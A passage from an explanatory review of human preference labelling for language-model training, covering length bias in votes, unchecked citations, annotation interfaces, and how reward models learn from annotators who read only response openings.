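The usual way to measure the effect is to add the difference in length to the Bradley-Terry formula as a covariate, an extra variable that may help explain the votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this for the public votes on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. With length as the only covariate, the formula is

P(A wins) = σ( β_A − β_B + γz )

where β_A and β_B are the strengths of the models that wrote the two responses, and z is a rescaled version of

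(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the length difference by the two answers' combined length makes a 20-token difference count for more between short answers. Before rescaling, the result is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. The regression fits the models' strengths and γ to the votes together. Ranking the models by strength alone then estimates how they would do if their answers were equally long.

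LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length. If length is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, a response one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's would win 56% of the time. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold type were all 0.031 or less. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so the apparent appeal of lists probably came largely from the length of the answers that used them.

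Controlling for length and formatting lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Arena has since used the same technique for other biases. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two covariates added in May 2026 for votes collected during ordinary chats. One corrects for a preference for the response on the left, and the other for the advantage a model gets when a model from the same company wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

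Length affects votes more on some sites than on others. *SciArena* (2025), a site where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, compares its length coefficient with those of three other sites. The table also includes the coefficient for factual lookups in *Search Arena* and converts each coefficient to a win rate as above.

| Votes | Coefficient for length | Win rate when one standard deviation longer |
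|---|---|---|
| Search Arena, all questions | 0.33 | 58% |
| Vision Arena | 0.27 | 57% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.25 | 56% |
| Search Arena, factual lookups | 0.16 | 54% |
| SciArena | 0.14 | 54% |

The low figure for factual lookups fits the idea that people want length when it brings useful detail. But answers to these questions are also short, so voters have less need to use length as a shortcut. *SciArena* treats its low coefficient as a sign of more reliable votes, though it could also reflect the kinds of questions researchers ask.

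Votes are much more lopsided when the responses differ greatly in length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers votes by users of the company's chat application. A response 2,000 tokens shorter than the other response won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These raw figures include any real advantage of the models that write longer responses. After Scale AI controlled for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth.

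### Does the extra length contain anything useful?

Two recent studies reach different conclusions. One, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), reanalyzed 12,249 SciArena comparisons and controlled for the amount of unique content in each response. It estimated unique content with a program that measures how much of one text's meaning the other text covers. A response one standard deviation further ahead in unique content was 4.2 percentage points more likely to win. With content and citations held constant, a longer response was 1.2 percentage points less likely to win, but this difference was not statistically significant.

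We would expect this if researchers want content and longer responses simply contain more of it. However, unique content isn't necessarily correct or useful, and a reader can notice an extra topic from its heading without reading the text below it.

Extra length seems to be a worse guide to quality in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer than rejected ones, even when they were no better on the qualities that matter for safety. The preferred answers tended to score lower on those qualities.

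In some datasets, chosen and rejected responses differ too little in length for length to explain many choices. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were only slightly longer on average, and that length alone could not reliably separate them from rejected ones. The difference was also small in PreferRead.

A preference for longer responses also doesn't prove that annotators skimmed. Many AI judges favor longer answers too, even though they process the full text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer improved its rank by 1.31 places on one set of questions, after the researchers accounted for which model wrote it and where it appeared.

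### Making the weaker answer longer

To separate the effect of length from that of quality, researchers have to change the length themselves. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to doing this with human judges. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers to 30 legal tasks, and 51 practicing lawyers compared them in pairs. The lawyers chose the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time. The answer intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the lawyers could have been responding to either length or quality.

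In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude wrote a new version of the weaker answer with the same quality instructions and a higher word count. The new version was meant to exceed the excellent answer's length by as much as the old one had fallen short of it. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000.

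The excellent answers had won 70.3% of these comparisons, and now they won only 43.7%. To estimate how much of the original advantage came from length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answers as much as being shorter now hurt them:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

L is the part of the original advantage associated with length, and Q is the rest. Solving the equations gives an L of 13.3 percentage points and a Q of 7.0, so about 66% of the advantage was associated with length. This share is very uncertain because there were only 12 lawyers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 94%.

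The experiment didn't hold content fixed. A legal answer three times as long may contain more useful analysis, so the lawyers may have been right to prefer it. Yang and colleagues therefore don't claim that the whole effect is bias. Padding an answer with repetition would be a cleaner test because it adds only length, but no study covered here has done this with human annotators.

The time the lawyers took makes the shortcut more plausible. The researchers encouraged them to spend no more than 20 minutes on each comparison, but the median comparison took 1.92 minutes, in which an average reader can read 457 words. In about half of the comparisons, the two answers differed in length by more than 457 words. Based on the reported differences and ratios, the three answers to a typical task had very roughly 1,000, 1,450 and 2,050 words. Each lawyer compared all three pairs, so she could reuse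 what she had read, but three comparisons at the median pace leave time to read only about 1,370 of the roughly 4,500 words in the three answers.

Yang and colleagues also suggest that favoring longer answers may partly explain this speed. If so, the lawyers mostly noticed which answer was longer and paid little attention to how much longer it was. In the original comparisons, they chose the better answer 64.0% of the time when the answers differed least in length and 65.7% when they differed most.

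### How training amplifies a small preference

The best-known evidence of amplification comes from an early RLHF study, *A Long Way to Go* (2023), in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets, then used them to train language models with 7 billion parameters. Only WebGPT, a set of answers to general questions, had labels from human annotators. The labels for Stack came from votes on technical answers, and those for RLCD came from prompting a model to write good and bad responses.

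| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Longer response gets the higher reward (estimate) | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| Average tokens before and after reinforcement learning | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |

The third row converts each correlation into an estimated percentage, assuming that lengths and rewards follow bell curves. These estimates suggest that the WebGPT reward model favored the longer response far more consistently than the annotators did.

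A reward model can favor length more consistently than annotators do, partly because its scores don't contain the random errors of individual annotators. If annotators slightly prefer longer responses but often choose for other reasons, a model that learns only the preference for length will apply it every time. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models learned little from most training examples. In most of the examples the models learned easily, the longer response had won. Their most confident mistakes came from favoring the longer response when the shorter one had won.

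The effect on the language model was large. For WebGPT, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained when Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length. They also trained a model by rewarding only length, up to a target. AI judges preferred this model to the starting one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the ordinary reward model.

Balancing the data doesn't always solve the problem. When the researchers removed examples until longer and shorter responses won equally often, the correlation for RLCD fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The correlation for WebGPT disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the model had apparently learned little besides length.

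These results come from small models and early datasets, so they don't show how strong the effect is today. Among the AI judges that Hou and colleagues tested, Gemma and Qwen strongly favored longer responses, but Skywork, the only one trained as a reward model, had almost no such preference.

### Cues that people don't check

Citations provide more direct evidence that voters rely on appearances. In *Search Arena*, responses with more citations won more often (coefficient 0.209). The researchers used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Citing irrelevant pages was associated with nearly as large an advantage as citing supporting ones (coefficients 0.27 and 0.29).

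Voters apparently either seldom opened the links or didn't mind what they found. This is a failure to check sources, which can happen even when someone reads every word of both responses. The result is also only a correlation, and models that cite a lot may be better in other ways.

Researchers seem to judge citations more strictly. On SciArena, they clearly preferred citations that supported the text. Hou and colleagues found that these voters favored responses with more varied sources but fewer citations overall. In a second dataset, ResearchQA, people who had or were studying for PhDs penalized responses whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list.

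At least some annotators must have looked at the end of the response to notice such a mismatch. But the dataset had only 169 usable comparisons, all between the same two models. If one model produced more mismatches, the penalty might reflect that model's other faults.

A confident tone can also make errors harder to notice. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive responses were and found that people preferred the more assertive ones, and that tone distorted how they marked errors. Overall preference scores also underweighted factual errors and inconsistency. Tone is a poor guide to how sure a model is. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), the correlation between measured assertiveness and the model's internal certainty was 0.064.

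Tone can affect careful readers as well as skimmers, but it should matter more to an annotator who stops early, because she can notice the confident tone of the first sentence without reaching a mistake later in the response.

On Scale AI's platform, users tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. The company suspects that people associate a longer wait with deeper thinking, but slower models may also differ in ways that the company's regression didn't control for.

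### Are labels on longer responses less accurate?

If annotators read a limited number of words, their labels should become less accurate as responses get longer. The earlier formula for annotators who read only first halves extends to any share f of a response. If all passages matter equally and are unrelated in quality, an annotator will agree with a full reading with probability

P = 1/2 + arcsin(√f) / π

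If the annotator always reads 250 words, she will agree 75% of the time on 500-word responses, as before, but only 67% on 1,000-word responses and 62% on 2,000-word responses. Agreement would fall more slowly if good openings usually came with good endings, and it would not fall at all if she always read the same share of each response.

The studies covered here don't test this prediction directly, which would require pairs of different lengths with known correct answers. *JudgmentBench* reports accuracy by the difference in length between two answers rather than their total length. *Preferred, Not Safer* finds the same negative link between preference and safety for shorter and longer case descriptions, but those are the lengths of the prompts. The higher error rate on long cases is for the models' answers, not the annotators' choices.

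Overall agreement figures don't help much either. In *Search Arena*, experts agreed with users' votes on 68% of a small sample, excluding ties, but the paper doesn't break this down by length. The slower progress through long responses in IFLLM doesn't measure accuracy.

### What a length correction can do

Correcting for length can make a ranking much harder to manipulate. AlpacaEval, an automatic test, used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's responses with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that the baseline's score rose from 22.9% to 64.3% when it was told to give detail instead of being brief. They fitted a regression with a length term, much like Arena's, and set that term to zero, which narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

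The corrected ranking also matched Chatbot Arena's more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. It therefore predicts human votes better, but those votes had their own length bias.

Corrections can also go wrong. Dubois and colleagues noticed that a developer could cheat by cutting off responses to questions its model handled badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to the short length. They limited the size of the length term to prevent this. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model never writes short responses, the regression's estimate of how they would do may also be far off, because it is based on little data.

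Removing the entire effect of length could overcorrect, because part of the preference for longer responses is reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often rate thorough explanations above vague ones, and that some prompts explicitly ask for detail. LMSYS likewise warns that its regression can't rule out a link between length and real quality. If longer answers to legal questions win because they cover more exceptions, subtracting the whole effect penalizes models for being thorough. Votes and word counts alone don't show how much of the preference comes from useful content.

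### Why it can't restore an unread tail

Suppose the quality of a response is the sum of o for its opening and t for its tail. An annotator who reads only the openings, and also favors length, chooses A with probability

σ( o_A − o_B + γz )

Even if the developer estimates γ perfectly and subtracts γz, only o_A − o_B remains. The difference between the tails, t_A − t_B, did not affect the annotator's choice, so no adjustment for length can recover it.

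In the tenant's item, both responses have about 500 words, so z is close to zero and the correction changes almost nothing. If the annotator chose A for its opening, the corrected label still favors A, which has the wrong deadline.

When the lengths do differ, correcting for length may even remove the label's only information about the endings. If longer responses usually have more useful endings, an annotator who favors them without reading to the end will pick the response with the better ending more often than chance. Subtracting the length effect leaves a label based only on the openings.

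## How does the interface change what is read?

An annotation screen can make the end of a response easier or harder to skip, but nobody seems to have shown people the same responses in different layouts and recorded what they read. Studies of new interfaces have measured other things. Annotators' choices matched earlier crowd labels slightly more often with the interface in *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the passages they liked and disliked, which took 9% longer than a plain choice and produced better training data. Neither study shows that annotators read more of the endings.

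### What each layout makes easy to skip

| Layout | Easy to skip | What encourages fuller reading |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses side by side | The rest of the response that looks weaker | Annotators can check one response against the other |
| One response at a time, with a rating for each | Details that seem unlikely to change the rating | There is no second response to turn to |
| Scrolling boxes | Everything below the edge of the box | Nothing, but software can log how far people scroll |
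| Ranking many responses | Most of any response that starts badly | Responses of similar quality need a closer look |
| A vote inside a chat | Anything after the part the user needed | The user wants the answer for herself |

The screen used by He, Qi and colleagues shows the conversation on the left and the two responses at the upper right, above a three-point scale that includes a tie. An annotator who finds both openings equally good can mark a tie and move on. CH-Wang and colleagues told annotators to use ties "very, very rarely", which gives people a reason to look further for a difference, or to guess. A side-by-side layout may also lead annotators to treat the two responses differently, as the left-right differences in IFLLM suggest.

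Annotators who rate responses one at a time aren't tempted to stop reading one and move to the other. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT, an early assistant model, rated each response from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the responses to a prompt. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators score each response for factual grounding, safety and format before they compare responses side by side. An error anywhere can lower the score for factual grounding, so a conscientious annotator has to look through the whole text, though a hurried one can give every response the same score.

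Some projects collect ratings of single responses without a comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) gathered such ratings separately from choices between pairs. Someone who only rates single responses would never see the tenant's two filing deadlines together, so she would be less likely to notice that they conflict. OASST-ETC displayed responses one at a time, but they were too short to show whether this layout helps with long texts.

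Scrolling boxes, like those in IFLLM, hide the end of a long response until the annotator scrolls. Logging how far annotators scroll would be an easy way to find text they could not have read, but it would not confirm that they read the rest, since people can scroll to the bottom without reading.

Ranking produces many labels from one reading. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which gives between six and 36 pairs. Reading a 100-word prompt and nine 500-word responses takes about 19 minutes, or 32 seconds per pair, compared with 4.6 minutes for a pair on its own. However, skipping the end of one response affects all eight pairs that include it. The temptation to skip text is even greater when annotators only have to pick the best of four responses, as in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), because they can reject three after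 a few lines.

People who vote inside a chat read for their own purposes. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French site where visitors see two anonymous answers side by side and can continue the conversation before voting. They can react to single messages or choose the better conversation as a whole, and the site then reveals which models they used. A tenant who only wanted to know what to do first might stop reading once she had her answer. Curiosity about the models could also make some visitors vote sooner. A vote after several exchanges covers earlier answers that the visitor may barely remember.

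### How DxHF works

DxHF adds a "decompose" button to an ordinary comparison. When the annotator clicks it, the two responses move apart and two lists of short claims appear between them. The software prepares the lists in three steps.

1. It splits each response into sentences, and GPT-4o breaks each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information, keeping the original words where possible. "You can sue in small claims court, but you must file within 30 days" would become "You can sue in small claims court" and "You must file within 30 days".
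2. Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation. Less relevant claims appear in lighter gray. All claims stay in their original order unless the annotator sorts them by relevance.
3. The software links claims with similar meanings across the two lists and labels each link with a keyword. When the annotator points at a keyword, the linked claims and the original passages light up.

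Linking could help with the tenant's item. A line would probably connect the two deadlines, so the annotator might notice the conflict even if she would never have read that far in the full text. She would still have to find out which deadline was right.

Shi and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated annotators. GPT-4o scored the helpfulness of either whole responses or separate claims, and the simulated annotator chose response A over response B with probability σ(β(s(A) − s(B))), where s is the score and β sets how consistently the higher-scoring response is chosen. Splitting responses into claims and using both relevance scores and links gave the most accurate choices at every value of β.

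Part of this advantage may come from how the scores are combined. The paper says it averaged the scores of a response's claims, but its formula adds them. Adding makes the differences between responses larger, which makes choices less random even if the scores contain no better information. For example, suppose each of ten claims scores 0.1 higher in one response than in the other. With β at 2, the better response has a 55% chance of being chosen if the scores are averaged, but an 88% chance if they are added, because the difference grows from 0.1 to 1.

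### Does DxHF make labels better?

In the test with real people, 160 Prolific participants each compared ten pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 dialogue data, five with DxHF and five with an ordinary display. Their choices matched the dataset's labels 61.6% of the time with the ordinary display and 66.3% with DxHF, an improvement of 4.7 percentage points. Excluding people who were fully certain of their answers, the improvement was 6.4 points.

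Participants took 18 seconds longer per item on average with DxHF. An average reader can read 71 words in that time, but participants may have spent it learning the tool or exploring the links. Shi and colleagues didn't record what participants read.

The study used only ten pairs, so a different selection could have given a different result. The researchers also removed questions that needed specialist knowledge and pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 30 words. This made the test cleaner but excluded the kinds of items on which annotators might need the most help.

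The reference labels are themselves choices by crowdworkers, so many of them may be wrong. Suppose a share q of them is right, and a participant is right with probability p, independently of whether the label is. Her choices will match the labels with probability

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If q is 80%, matching 61.6% of the labels means being right 69% of the time, and matching 66.3% means being right 77% of the time. On these assumptions, DxHF would have improved accuracy by almost eight percentage points, more than the study reports.

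The calculation fails if the original annotators made systematic mistakes. If they chose response A in the tenant's item because they stopped reading before its incorrect deadline, a participant who found the error with DxHF and chose B would be marked wrong. A tool that directed everyone to the same attractive opening points would score well on such items. To rule this out, researchers would need to use errors they planted themselves or reference labels from people who were confirmed to have read both responses.

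The gray shading also leaves part of the annotator's decision to a model, which scores each claim's relevance to the conversation, not its truth or importance. It would probably fade the sympathy in response B, which some tenants value, and it could fade an important warning that seems off topic. Annotators can still read the full text, but one participant warned that they might not, and would miss the overall impression. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the AI could introduce its own bias, and say DxHF is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence.

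In a smaller study of which features helped, 36 people made three comparisons with each of three versions of the interface, or 108 choices per version. Their choices matched the reference labels 66.7% of the time with the full version, 65.7% without links and about 63% without shading. These are roughly 72, 71 and 68 matches, so the differences are far too small to show which feature mattered.

### Marking the good and bad passages

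CH-Wang and colleagues gave four annotators a harder task. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers, and a small Llama model wrote two long answers to each. The annotators highlighted passages in both answers, ticked reasons such as "It's too wordy", then chose the better answer and explained why. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer.

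Annotators took 455 seconds for the full task and 419 for a plain choice. The 36-second difference is surprisingly small, given that the full task typically involved about ten highlights and 40 ticked reasons per pair. Annotators may have made up their minds while marking, which would have saved time on the choice itself. The timings may also reflect differences in the people or items, since the paper doesn't explain how either was assigned to the two tasks.

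The researchers used the marks to create new training pairs. The Llama model rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each new version became the chosen response in a pair with the version before it. The researchers then trained the model on different sets of pairs, and both people and an AI judge compared the results. The table gives Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a score.

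| Training data | Pairs | Elo from people | Elo from AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Plain choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| First correction to each answer | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and fully corrected answers | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Every correction as a separate pair | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The last model leads the one trained on plain choices by 169 points, which means that people would prefer the last model's answers about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 51% to 81%, because the human ratings come from only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts. The AI judge made many more comparisons and found a clearer advantage.

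The experiment didn't test having the model rewrite its answers without human marks. Some of the gain might therefore come from the rewriting alone, and the results don't show how much the annotators contributed.

Still, pairing a response with a corrected version of it has an advantage when annotators leave text unread. In an ordinary pair, the choice counts for or against every word of both responses. When the two versions differ mainly in one corrected passage, most of the credit goes to the correction, because the unread text is nearly the same in both. Training is then less likely to reward an ending that nobody judged, though any error in that ending stays uncorrected.

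### Do the marks prove that annotators read the tail?

A comment on a passage near the end is good evidence that the annotator looked at that passage, but not that she read everything before it. If she leaves the ending unmarked, she may not have read it, or she may have found it acceptable. CH-Wang and colleagues told annotators to read each response carefully but didn't tell them how many passages to mark. The four annotators showed negligible agreement on exact passages, so the absence of a mark from one annotator is weak evidence about an ending's quality.

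The paper doesn't report where in the answers the marks fell. Fewer marks towards the end would suggest that annotators stopped reading early, but the endings might also contain fewer faults. Planting errors at known positions would distinguish between these explanations.

Training on a random sample of 277 corrections produced a rating of 1602 from the AI judge, much better than the 1435 from training on first corrections. If the model made its corrections from the beginning of the answer to the end, as described in the paper's main text, this could mean that comments on later passages were especially useful. But according to an appendix, the researchers randomized the numbers that set the order, so the first corrections may not be the ones nearest the beginning.

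CH-Wang and colleagues also wonder whether annotators need to compare two answers or could mark just one. They suggest that comparing answers may have forced people to read carefully, but they didn't test this.

### Other ways to get more read

Studies of other designs have mostly measured accuracy or time. None has shown that a design makes annotators read more of a long response.

| Design | Effect on label accuracy | Cost |
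|---|---|---|
| Questions about the latter part of a response | Not tested | A new question for every item, and time to answer it |
| Written reasons | Not tested | About three times as long as a plain choice |
| Minimum times | Not tested | Fast readers have to wait |
| Sentence-by-sentence ratings | Not compared with ratings of whole responses | About 2.4 minutes per sentence, including research |
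| AI-written critiques | More flaws found, but no clear improvement in choices | No extra time for finding flaws |
| AI-selected evidence | Four percentage points higher on hard items, but no gain for practiced raters | An AI search for every item |
| AI-suggested labels | Labels moved towards the AI's | 12 to 37 seconds more per item |

A question about the later part of a response checks reading more directly than most golden questions do. For the tenant's item, the question could be which filing deadline response A gives. An annotator could search the text for "deadline" and skip the rest, so the question works best if it appears only after she has chosen a response and can no longer see the text.

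Existing checks are rarely this specific. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, kept only labels that passed its quality filters, which included an attention question with a verifiable answer. Random halves of its data then gave nearly identical overall results, but they would also match if everyone skipped the same text. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, annotators failed 11.6% of the comprehension questions, but these were about short quotations. Many studies have no checks. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers in which people evaluated long AI-written texts and found that only 6% reported filtering out poor data.

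Annotators who must write a reason have to think of something to say, but they can usually find it in the opening of the response. De Langis and colleagues asked for a reason for every choice, and annotators still skipped more words towards the end. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites a finding that written feedback takes about three times as long as a choice. A developer could ask for one reason from the second half of each response, though nobody seems to have tested whether this helps.

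Minimum times are easy to add, but annotators can easily get around them. Shi and colleagues excluded people who spent less than ten seconds per response, but an average reader gets through only 40 words in that time. For a 100-word prompt and two 500-word responses, a developer could lock the buttons for 3.7 minutes, the time a fast reader needs, but annotators could still wait in another browser tab without reading.

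Rating a response sentence by sentence directs annotators' attention to the end as well as the beginning. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked whether single sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate, completing about 25 ratings an hour and getting 75.1% right. At that pace, checking two 500-word responses with 25 sentences each would take two hours and cost $24 at $12 an hour, compared with $0.92 for reading them once. Checking one random sentence from the end of each response would take about five minutes. Either way, the ratings measure only accuracy, not qualities such as organization and tone.

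### When AI points out the problems

AI-written critiques can help people find flaws without making them read more. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), labelers criticized summaries of long passages, and some of them were shown eight critiques from a model. Labelers found deliberate flaws in the summaries 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. In an earlier version of the experiment, labelers took almost the same time with eight critiques (6.26 minutes) as with none (6.27 minutes).

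Labelers were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, and most of the critiques they submitted with help came from the model, so the extra flaws don't show that they read more. When Saunders and colleagues tried critiques on comparisons between responses, people chose faster. Critiques written by people improved accuracy, but the improvement from the model's critiques was within the margin of error. Models have improved greatly since 2022, so their critiques might now help with comparisons too.

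The form of the help also matters. Jain and colleagues tested several forms on sentences their AI was unsure about. Raters got 69.3% right without help and 73.3% when they saw search results and quotations that the AI had selected. When raters also saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence, they relied on it too much and did worse on the sentences it had judged wrongly. Once raters had experience, the selected evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate.

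AI suggestions can also make annotators agree more without making them more accurate. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, annotators chose themes for quotations from community meetings. Without suggestions, all five annotators agreed on 8% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed. When those labels were already highlighted on the screen, all five agreed on 38%. Annotators also took longer with suggestions, partly because they had to rate them.

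An AI summary of each response would save more reading than any of these designs, but it could omit the detail that should decide the choice, such as the deadline in a response about filing in small claims court. None of these studies tested having annotators read summaries instead of the responses. It would be safer to have the AI point the annotator to a passage near the end and let her judge it. Saunders and colleagues tried something similar by adding quotations to their critiques, with buttons that scrolled to the right place. This saved labelers almost a minute but didn't help them find more flaws.

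## What does a reward model learn from judgements made on openings?

If annotators choose between responses by their openings, the reward model learns to score openings. That score predicts the annotators' choices as well as any score can, but it may rank a pair the opposite way from someone who reads both responses to the end. Annotators who guess at random do less damage, because guessing shrinks the difference between two scores without changing which response scores higher. Collecting more labels can therefore correct for random guessing, but not for annotators all skipping the same part.

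### The best-fitting score

As in the section on length, suppose that a response is worth o(a) + t(b) to a full reader, the value of its opening a plus the value of its tail b. Adding the two is a simplification, since a last paragraph that contradicts the first would change what the first is worth. An annotator who decides from the openings alone chooses A over B with probability

P(A chosen) = σ( o(a_A) − o(a_B) )

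Suppose annotators choose A in a share p of many judgements on the same pair, and the reward model predicts a share q. The average training loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q equals p. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the difference between the two fitted scores is therefore o(a_A) − o(a_B). The fitted score is o(a) plus a constant for each prompt, and the tail has dropped out. Replacing a correct deadline in the tail with a wrong one would leave the score unchanged.

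This result holds even if annotators don't follow the logistic formula, as long as the developer samples the two responses independently and the tails don't influence the choice. Replacing any score that depends on the tail with its average over all the tails that could follow the same opening can't raise the expected loss, because the loss is a convex function of the score difference (its curve bends upwards).

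Developers often test a reward model on choices held out of its training data. That test can't reveal the problem if the same kind of annotator made those choices in the same way. A reward model that penalized the wrong deadline would even score lower on the test than one that ignored the deadline.

### Credit for tails that nobody read

With limited data, the rest of the response may still affect the reward model's score. Good openings often come with good continuations, so features of the continuation help predict which opening annotators liked. A reward model trained on too few examples to separate the two will base its score partly on each.

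A linear regression with a penalty on large weights shows how this works. Let ρ be the correlation between the quality of the opening and the quality of the tail, and k the strength of the penalty relative to the amount of data. If the labels depend only on the opening, then

weight on tail / weight on opening = kρ / (1 + k − ρ²)

When ρ and k are both 0.5, the tail gets a fifth as much weight as the opening. Ten times as much data reduces k to 0.05, and the tail's weight falls to about 3% of the opening's. In this case, more labels of the same kind make the reward model less sensitive to the tail.

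The credit that unread endings get by accident can be useful, because it favors endings that resemble those of well-liked responses. But it probably goes mostly to features that run through a whole response, such as clear wording or numbered steps. If responses with practical openings usually end with a list of steps, the reward model may reward such lists, but it won't learn from this whether a deadline in the list is right.

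### One pair, worked through

Suppose response A in the tenant's item leads by 1 on the opening because its first step is useful, and trails by 3 on the tail because it gives the wrong deadline. It then trails by 2 overall, so full readers choose it 11.9% of the time, while annotators who read only the openings choose it 73.1% of the time.

A real workforce probably contains both kinds of reader. If 30% read everything, A wins

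0.3 × 11.9% + 0.7 × 73.1% ≈ 54.8%

of the time. The score difference that predicts this share is log(0.548 / 0.452), or about +0.19, when the full readers' difference is −2. The table compares this with a workforce in which the other annotators flip a coin.

| Share of full readers | A chosen, if the rest judge openings | Fitted difference | A chosen, if the rest guess | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
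| 0% | 73.1% | +1.00 | 50.0% | 0.00 |
| 10% | 67.0% | +0.71 | 46.2% | −0.15 |
| 30% | 54.8% | +0.19 | 38.6% | −0.47 |
| 50% | 42.5% | −0.30 | 31.0% | −0.80 |
| 70% | 30.3% | −0.83 | 23.3% | −1.19 |
| 100% | 11.9% | −2.00 | 11.9% | −2.00 |

If annotators who don't read everything judge by openings, the majority favors B, the right response, only when more than about 38% of annotators read everything. If they guess instead, the majority favors B as long as any annotators read everything.

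These differences hold if the reward model can fit this pair exactly. A real reward model shares its parameters across many pairs, so it fits this one only approximately.

### Random errors and shared ones

An annotator who guesses is as likely to err towards A as towards B, so her errors cancel out over many labels. But annotators who skip the endings all err towards A on this pair, even if they work independently, so their errors don't cancel out.

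*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) draws the same distinction for annotators whose judgements shift under stress. It presents a hypothesis with illustrative numbers and doesn't measure the effect. If a share f of the labels come from people whose probability of choosing A has shifted by δ, the overall share of labels preferring A shifts by f × δ, however many labels the developer collects. In the tenant's pair, δ is 61 percentage points and f is 70%, so the shift is 43 points.

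They also point out that people who work under the same conditions may make correlated errors, in which case the number of labels overstates the evidence. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and each gives one label, their 1,000 labels give only about as much information as 48 independent ones. Correlation makes the estimates less precise, but the average shifts by f × δ whether or not the errors are correlated.

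Extra labels on the tenant's pair would only make the wrong ranking more certain. If 30% of annotators read in full and the rest judge openings, a majority of 101 labels favors A about 83% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 labels does so 99.9% of the time. If the rest guessed instead, a majority of 101 labels would favor A less than 1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of three annotators on each item doesn't help either, since it raises A's share from 54.8% to 57.1%.

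The earlier bell-curve estimate implies that labels based on the first half of each response favor the wrong response in 10% to 25% of pairs. In the other pairs they favor the right one, but possibly by the wrong margin.

### Corrections for noisy labels

Standard corrections for noise assume random errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Robust DPO, a version of DPO for labels that flip at random with a known probability ε. It computes the loss once with the label as recorded and once with the label reversed, then combines them:

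L_robust = [ (1 − ε) L(recorded) − ε L(reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

On average this equals the loss on clean labels. When ε reaches 0.5, the denominator is zero, because the labels contain no information.

If 70% of annotators guess, the effect is the same as flipping 35% of the full readers' labels. Correcting A's share for that rate gives (0.3858 − 0.35) / 0.30, or 11.9%, which is the share full readers would give A. But if the 70% judge by openings, A's share is 54.8%, and the same correction raises it to 65.8%, even further from the full readers' 11.9%.

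Other methods look for individual labels that seem wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested one in simulations where some errors were random and others were linked to a feature unrelated to the true preference. When set to recover flipped labels, the method corrected between 27% and 85% of them, and it corrected more when the errors were clearer. No method could correct flipped labels when the true preference between the two responses was slight.

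A method that looks for wrong labels by comparing each one with the rest of the data could flag the wrong ones when most annotators skip endings. The data would then favor good openings, and the labels flagged as wrong would often come from annotators who had read to the end.

### What annotators assume about the rest

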